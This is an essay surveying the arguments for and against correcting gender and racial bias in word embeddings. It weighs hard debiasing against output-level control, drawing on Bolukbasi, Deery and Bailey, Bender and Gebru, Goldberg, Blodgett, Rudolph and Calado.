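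### The case for a neutral default

Bolukbasi and colleagues favor correcting the embedding before systems use it. Most earlier fairness methods dealt with a known decision about known people. An embedding comes with neither, and the researchers found it unclear how to apply those methods without a classification task. Systems built on the vectors might also strengthen the stereotypes in them, and the corrected vectors did about as well as the originals on standard tests. The researchers therefore recommend that developers "err on the side of neutrality" and use corrected vectors as much as possible.

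Not knowing the application is a weaker reason to correct an embedding than it seems, because Bolukbasi and colleagues say the list of gender-specific words should ideally suit the application, which a publisher can't ensure without knowing what it is. The correction also covers only gender. In the same Google News vectors, "lawyer" and "parliamentarian" were among the occupations nearest "whites" on the line from "minorities" to "whites", and "butler" and "footballer" were among those nearest "minorities". The researchers left race to future work, so a developer who downloaded their corrected vectors would still get these associations.

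The main example of amplification in "Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?" is a hypothetical search of a university directory that ranks John's page above Mary's. The embedding helps the search engine by linking "PhD student" with "graduate research assistant", but it could easily raise John's rank too, because it also links men with computing. Later measurements don't support the word "often" in the abstract's claim that the widespread use of embeddings "often tends to amplify these biases". Some programs amplify gender associations, others don't, and several recent language models favor the groups that employers have tended to reject.

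A stereotype can also spread without any system being more biased than its training data. Deery and Bailey describe how this could happen. A model learns a stereotype from the people who wrote its training text, and its output reaches many more people. Repetition makes claims easier to believe, so some of these readers may repeat the stereotype in text that later models learn from. This is a good reason to intervene somewhere, but correcting the output interrupts this cycle just as well as correcting the vectors.

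The claim that correction barely reduces an embedding's performance rests on tests of word similarity and analogies, where scores hardly changed. Those tests wouldn't detect the loss of information about who does which job, which Sutton and colleagues found when they removed the gender direction. Correction can therefore do serious harm to a program that relies on information about who works as a nurse, even if it does little to one that only has to link nurses with hospitals.

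Bolukbasi and colleagues concede that a developer could use the original vectors in special cases where the associations hold useful statistics. Their proposal is therefore about which vectors developers should use by default. They also consider the objection that embeddings merely reflect society, and that we should correct society instead. They answer that corrected systems might help society in a small way, and that machine learning should at least not make matters worse.

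### A camera that blurs

Deery and Bailey think it is often better to leave the vectors alone and control the output. They distinguish descriptive accuracy from normative correctness. A representation is descriptively accurate to the extent that it shows things as they are, as we expect of a camera, and normatively correct to the extent that it reflects how things ought to be, as we expect of a person.

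They imagine a camera called the iBlur, which blurs whatever is morally objectionable in a scene. If someone photographs a robbery with it, the robber comes out blurred, so the picture is less accurate and the police can't identify the robber from it. An audio recorder that cleaned up a boss's sexist remarks would destroy evidence in the same way.

On this view, an embedding should record how people use words. If it completes "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker", the answer is ethically wrong because it reflects usage accurately. (This is a poor example, since the answer depends on a rule against repeating words from the question.) Correcting the vectors makes them a less accurate record, and the lost information may be morally useful, for example as evidence of how people write about women.

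Real cameras aren't neutral either. Deery and Bailey cite the philosophers Shen-yi Liao and Bryce Huebner on early Kodak color film, which showed darker skin badly because its makers matched skin tones to a picture of a white model. Deery and Bailey reply that the comparison is with an ideal camera, and that the Kodak film was inaccurate about dark skin. This is fair, but it means that nobody can defend a given embedding by calling it a camera without first checking that it is accurate in the respect that matters.

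A larger problem with the comparison is that the original can be kept when a copy is corrected. A newspaper can blur a bystander's face on the front page and keep the original photograph for the court. Vectors are just as easy to copy, and Bolukbasi and colleagues didn't propose withdrawing the originals. Correcting the vectors therefore hides information only from people who can't access the uncorrected version. That is a real problem with commercial systems, because outsiders usually see only the output, but correcting the output would hide the evidence from them just as thoroughly.

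### How much freedom a task leaves

The amount of correction that makes sense depends on the task, and Deery and Bailey show this with a single sentence: "A proper wife should be as obedient as a slave". (It circulates online under Aristotle's name, and seems to be a loose paraphrase of the *Oeconomica*.)

If someone says something sexist to a speech recognition program, the program should write down those words. If live captions turned a speech by Donald Trump into a defense of feminism, viewers who relied on the captions couldn't hold him accountable for what he said. A translation program has slightly more freedom because most sentences have several acceptable translations, but whichever one it chooses has to keep the sexism.

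Captioning allows a wider range of acceptable outputs. For a photograph of a woman kitesurfing, "woman sailing" would be barely acceptable and "woman kitesurfing" would be better. "A disobedient wife" would be wrong because nothing in the picture shows that she is married or has disobeyed anyone. Even if her husband had forbidden her to kitesurf, the caption would still be wrong because it implies that women shouldn't kitesurf.

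A dialogue system has the most freedom. If a user asks how obedient a proper wife should be, the system should never answer with the sentence about slaves, but it may report the sentence if the user asks what Aristotle thought.

These cases show that no single rule about sexist output could suit every system. They are weaker evidence against correcting vectors, because correction doesn't delete the words "wife" and "obedient". Still, a speech recognition program might do worse with corrected vectors when the sound is unclear and it has to guess a word based on which words usually go together. Deery and Bailey likewise say that corrected vectors are poorly suited to sentiment analysis and text classification, which need an accurate picture of usage. They don't test this, and Speer's sentiment classifier worked well with vectors altered to weaken ethnic prejudice.

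### Pictures of chief executives

Google's decision to show more women in image searches for "CEO" seems to put fairness in conflict with accuracy. In Deery and Bailey's terms, the change made the results more normatively correct but less accurate. It may also have hidden useful evidence. A page of men suggests that few women run large companies, and people who never see such a page may not recognize the injustice.

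Yet they doubt that this case really poses their dilemma, because search results probably weren't accurate to begin with. They cite Safiya Noble's work on how a company's design choices, or users who manipulate rankings, can distort results. In 2016 a Twitter user, Kabir Alli, searched for pictures of "three black teenagers" and got mostly police mugshots, while a search for "three white teenagers" returned stock photographs of smiling youths. Neither set of results is a fair sample of teenagers, so correcting them would not make them less accurate.

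The dilemma arises only if a model is accurate and its outputs are wrong *because* it is accurate. Deery and Bailey give names to the four combinations:

| | Outputs are as they ought to be | Outputs are not as they ought to be |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | Utopia-land | Dilemma-land |
| Inaccurate model | Fantasy-land | Disaster-land |

They think nobody can reach Utopia-land until people stop expressing prejudice in the texts that models learn from. In Dilemma-land, one has to choose between correction, which may withhold useful information, and leaving the model alone, which may spread the bias. They recommend weighing these risks case by case, and they don't say that Google chose wrongly. They admit that controlling the output doesn't avoid the dilemma either, since someone still has to decide when to override an accurate output.

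Their argument would be clearer if "accurate" always referred to the same thing. Word vectors are accurate if they reflect how people write, but the CEO search is accurate if it reflects who runs companies. The New York Times vectors that linked "mosque" with "terror" accurately reflected the newspaper's writing but misrepresented Muslims. A product that corrected this association would withhold evidence about journalism, which most users would miss much less than a fact about the world. Even for the CEO search, a sentence giving the 5% figure would inform people better than a page of 20 pictures that matched it by including one woman.

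### Specifying acceptable behavior

Deery and Bailey also have a practical objection to hard debiasing. People have to choose and check words at several steps, so the method depends on repeated manual adjustment, and those people may add their own biases. But people have to write the rules for outputs too, so this objection isn't a reason to prefer either approach.

They model bias control on orchestra auditions in which musicians play behind a screen, so that the panel can't see whether a violinist is a woman. They present this as control at the output stage, but the screen withholds information before the panel judges. The closest equivalent in software is deleting names and pronouns from job applications, which narrowed the gap between qualified men and women for all five embeddings in the recruitment table above. "Correct the system, not the embedding" therefore covers several remedies.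 Talat and Blodgett list interventions in the training data, the representations, the training objective, and the output, where a blocklist or a second classifier can stop a text before the user sees it.

Caliskan and colleagues recommended describing acceptable behavior explicitly. One way is to set a mathematical standard of nondiscrimination that a system's decisions must meet. Another is to build the system from separate parts, with one part that learns the regularities of language and another that contains explicit rules of conduct. People can do something similar when they know a stereotype and decide not to act on it.

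A recruiter could require, for example, that the program shortlist qualified men and qualified women at rates no more than five percentage points apart. Anyone with the data can check this without interpreting cosine similarities. Writing such a rule also makes the moral choice explicit, because standards can conflict. In the earlier example of a disease that is more common in women, a program that flags equal numbers of women and men must either miss some sick women or flag some healthy men. Whoever writes the standard must decide whether equal flagging or accurate detection matters more.

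The weakness of this approach is that each developer has to foresee the harm. Speer noticed the prejudice against Mexicans only because Mexican restaurants ranked too low, and a developer with less time might have released the program. Talat and Blodgett add that people keep finding uses for language technology that its makers never imagined, and that fairness may mean different things in a tutoring program and in one that writes stories or plans trips. A publisher who corrects an embedding also has to foresee which associations will do harm, but does the work only once, and thousands of developers can benefit.

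This is the best argument for a neutral default, and one can state what it requires. Suppose the publisher releases both versions and has to choose which one people get unless they ask for the other. The choice matters only for developers who don't think about the question. Among their systems, let *a* be the number in which the association would harm people, H the average harm, and *e* the fraction of that harm which correction really prevents. Let *b* be the number that need the association and L the average loss from weakening it. The corrected version is the better default if

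a × e × H > b × L.

A historian of women's work knows that gender matters to the project and will probably ask for the original embedding, so *b* may well be small. A recruiter's programmer may never consider the question, which makes *a* larger. So far the formula supports Bolukbasi and colleagues.

The value of *e* is in doubt. After hard debiasing, words' relations to their neighbors still carry gender information, and when Sun and colleagues tried the method on hate speech detection, some results got worse. If *e* is near zero, the default accomplishes nothing, and *e* could be negative if developers see the word "debiased" and skip their own tests. The case for a neutral default therefore depends on showing that correction changes what systems do, which the original tests of analogies and word similarity couldn't show.

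### Whose language the texts represent

The dilemma assumes that the model is accurate. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) denies this of models trained on huge collections of web text. The paper is mainly about large language models, but its definition of a language model covers any system that learns to predict words, and its history of language models includes word vectors.

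Bender and colleagues argue that the dominant view is more likely to survive at every stage of producing training data, and that English training data therefore overrepresents white supremacist and misogynistic views relative to the population. Internet access is uneven, so younger people and people in rich countries write more of the text. Reddit, Twitter and Wikipedia are open to everyone in principle, but their moderation practices make them less welcoming to marginalized groups. Web crawlers then miss some discussions, and filters remove part of what the crawlers collect. Bender and colleagues recommend that developers collect only as much text as they can document.

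If this is right, accuracy is no reason to leave such a model uncorrected. Goldberg (2021), who also co-wrote "Lipstick on a Pig", accepts most of the Stochastic Parrots paper in *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, but objects to its assumption that the only legitimate aim is a model that reflects the world as it should be. He considers modeling language as people use it at least as valid. A program trained on text without slurs would fail to recognize abusive comments and let them through. Scholars who study a society through its writings need the prejudices left in, and a program that writes fiction may need characters who swear. Goldberg thinks the remedy may belong in the application, decided case by case.

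Part of the disagreement is about what the paper recommends. Goldberg first read its section on harms as a rule for how language models should behave. The next day he added that one could also read it as a list of risks for developers to consider, and that his charge of one-sidedness would then no longer apply. Another commenter insisted that the paper had never made the proposals Goldberg attacked.

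A more substantial reply came from a reader who agreed that a model of language use should reflect actual use, but asked whether a model trained on web text does so. The reader also saw no clear way to rule out that such a model produces offensive language more often than it appears in the training text. The central difficulty for Goldberg is that the argument supports aiming for a faithful model but doesn't show that any existing model is faithful.

 

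Better documentation would help both sides, since a scholar can learn a good deal from a model trained on Reddit if they know where its text came from.

Better sampling wouldn't remove every stereotype. Deery and Bailey imagine a model trained on everything anyone has ever written. If people write as though most nurses are women, "she" will still lie close to "nurse", because the association is historical and not a fault in the sample. They also cite Arianna Falbo and Travis LaCroix, who note that members of minorities often adopt the majority's way of writing, so including their text may not add their perspective.

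### Who is harmed, how and why

*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology, 54 of which dealt with embeddings. Thirty papers cited the unfair allocation of resources or opportunities as a reason for their work, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Papers on embeddings were especially likely to cite imagined effects on applications such as résumé screening without measuring those effects. One of the survey's examples is the warning by Bolukbasi and colleagues that embeddings risk introducing biases into real-world systems.

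Researchers should state which behavior of a system is harmful, in what way, to whom, and why. For example, they could write that a program ranks qualified men too low for nursing jobs, so these men lose interviews and are denied equal consideration. From that description, an engineer would also know what to test. Saying only that the vector for "nurse" is biased isn't enough, because it doesn't identify a harmful behavior or the people it affects.

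The survey's discussion of African American English shows why the details matter. Some programs rate tweets in this dialect as more offensive than other tweets. These ratings could lead readers to think worse of the dialect, get its speakers' posts removed, or force its speakers to change how they write.

Blodgett and colleagues hold that representational harms, such as a lower opinion of the dialect, matter in their own right. An engineer therefore can't dismiss every stereotype in an embedding just because no decision depends on it. But hardly anyone reads the vectors, so even these harms generally show up in the system's output.

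The requirement is hard for a publisher to meet, because the publisher can't name the people harmed by a system that doesn't exist yet. At most, the publisher can describe likely uses and defend correction as a precaution. That defense is respectable, but it doesn't show harm.

### Changing what people picture

Rudolph and colleagues see changing people's concepts as another purpose of debiasing. Philosophers call the deliberate revision of concepts "conceptual engineering." Astronomers did it when they adopted a concept of "planet" that excludes Pluto, and activists did it when they campaigned for a concept of rape that includes rape by a spouse.

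Both examples changed a definition, but Rudolph and colleagues are more interested in prototypes, the typical features that people associate with a concept. The prototype of an apple might be 70% red, 25% green and 5% yellow. Someone can accept that men fit the definition of a nurse but still picture a woman on hearing the word, and may then mistake a male nurse for a doctor. If language models showed millions of users a more even mix of male and female nurses, that prototype might change.

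This purpose conflicts directly with the ideal of a camera. If women make up 85% of nurses, a model that matches the figure is accurate, but someone with this purpose might want it to show more men. Rudolph and colleagues base their hope on research into how media portrayals affect people. They call it reasonable to predict similar effects from language models but report no test of that prediction. They also write about the text models produce for people, so editing static vectors would serve their purpose only if it changed something people read.

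The philosopher Neufeld doubts that engineering prototypes is usually feasible and would rather change beliefs about causes. Advocates for pit bulls, for example, could leave the association with aggression alone and argue that bad owners, not the dogs' nature, cause the aggression. Rudolph and colleagues regard this as a complement to their own approach. It requires no inaccuracy, since a system could report that most nurses are women and explain the social reasons. That explanation would also address Antony's worry that people mistake the effects of injustice for women's nature.

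### Thinking in pairs

Calado (2025), in *Some Myths About Bias*, criticizes the methods from the standpoint of queer studies, which examines how societies define gender and sexuality. Calado argues that a habit of thinking in opposites leads researchers to treat bias as either present or absent, and to assume that fairness means making the two sides of a pair symmetrical. The paper mostly leaves to future work the problem that a line from "he" to "she" has no place for nonbinary people.

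WEAT's effect size measures the degree of an association, not just whether it is present. But Calado is right that a single number can't distinguish a stereotype from an insult, or either from a lack of text about a group. Names that are rare in the training text tend to lie closer to negative words, so a group that writers mostly ignore can look like one they despise. Collecting more text about the group might help if writers ignore it, but make things worse if they despise it.

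"Bachelor" and "spinster" illustrate the objection to symmetry. "Spinster" is an insult, unlike "bachelor", which Hannah Devinney and colleagues note is also used for a degree. Equalizing the pair would give the two words the same vector apart from gender, and swapping them in the training text would treat them as interchangeable. Either change would obscure the insult, which a program that moderates comments might need to recognize.

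Calado also argues that some stereotypes are harmless in themselves. "Delicate" can mean subtle or weak, and in Calado's view its association with women does harm only when people build on it, for example by concluding that women need protection. But Bolukbasi and colleagues had already argued that even a flattering association, such as one between women and "attractive", can lead to discrimination if it weakens the association between women and "professional".

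Calado suggests adding unusual combinations to the training text instead of removing associations. One example is "the pretty doctor", which joins a stereotypically feminine adjective to a stereotypically masculine job. The paper calls this "amplifying bias", meaning that text is added, not that a system becomes more biased than its training text. This might loosen the link between doctors and men, but it relies on the stereotype that pretty people are women. Calado presents no experiment comparing it with debiasing.

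### Who should decide

Each of these positions requires someone to make a moral choice. Goldberg says that who decides what counts as a slur is a huge political issue. Rudolph and colleagues worry that only a few institutions can afford to train the largest models, so a handful of companies could end up with the power to reshape everyone's concepts. A widely used embedding raises the same worry on a smaller scale, although its users can inspect the file and replace it.

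Sometimes a developer can let the user choose. Google did this when it began offering both "he" and "she" for Turkish sentences that don't specify gender. This works because the person choosing is also the one who needs the translation. A job applicant has no such choice, since the employer picks the software and the applicant may never learn how it works.

Blodgett and colleagues therefore want the people affected to have a say, including on whether to build the system. They repeat a story from the sociologist Ruha Benjamin about an Apple employee working on how the voice assistant Siri handled different kinds of English. When the employee asked about African American English, the boss replied that Apple products were for "the premium market". Correcting Siri's word vectors would not have addressed that decision. Talat and Blodgett report a further demand that people be able to refuse to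 take part in training or using such systems.

Consultation has limits too, because members of a group disagree with one another. A publisher also can't consult the people affected by an embedding without knowing which systems will use it. A system's developer can consult them, because the developer knows who will use the system and whom it will be used to judge. The publisher can pass on other useful information with the file, such as where the text came from and which associations have already been altered.

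The law mostly concerns how people are treated, regardless of any bias in the embedding. The Civil Rights Act forbids employers to discriminate, and the California ruling that Workday must face discrimination claims shows that a company selling screening software may also be liable. In such a dispute, a record of whom the software rejected would be far more informative than a WEAT score.
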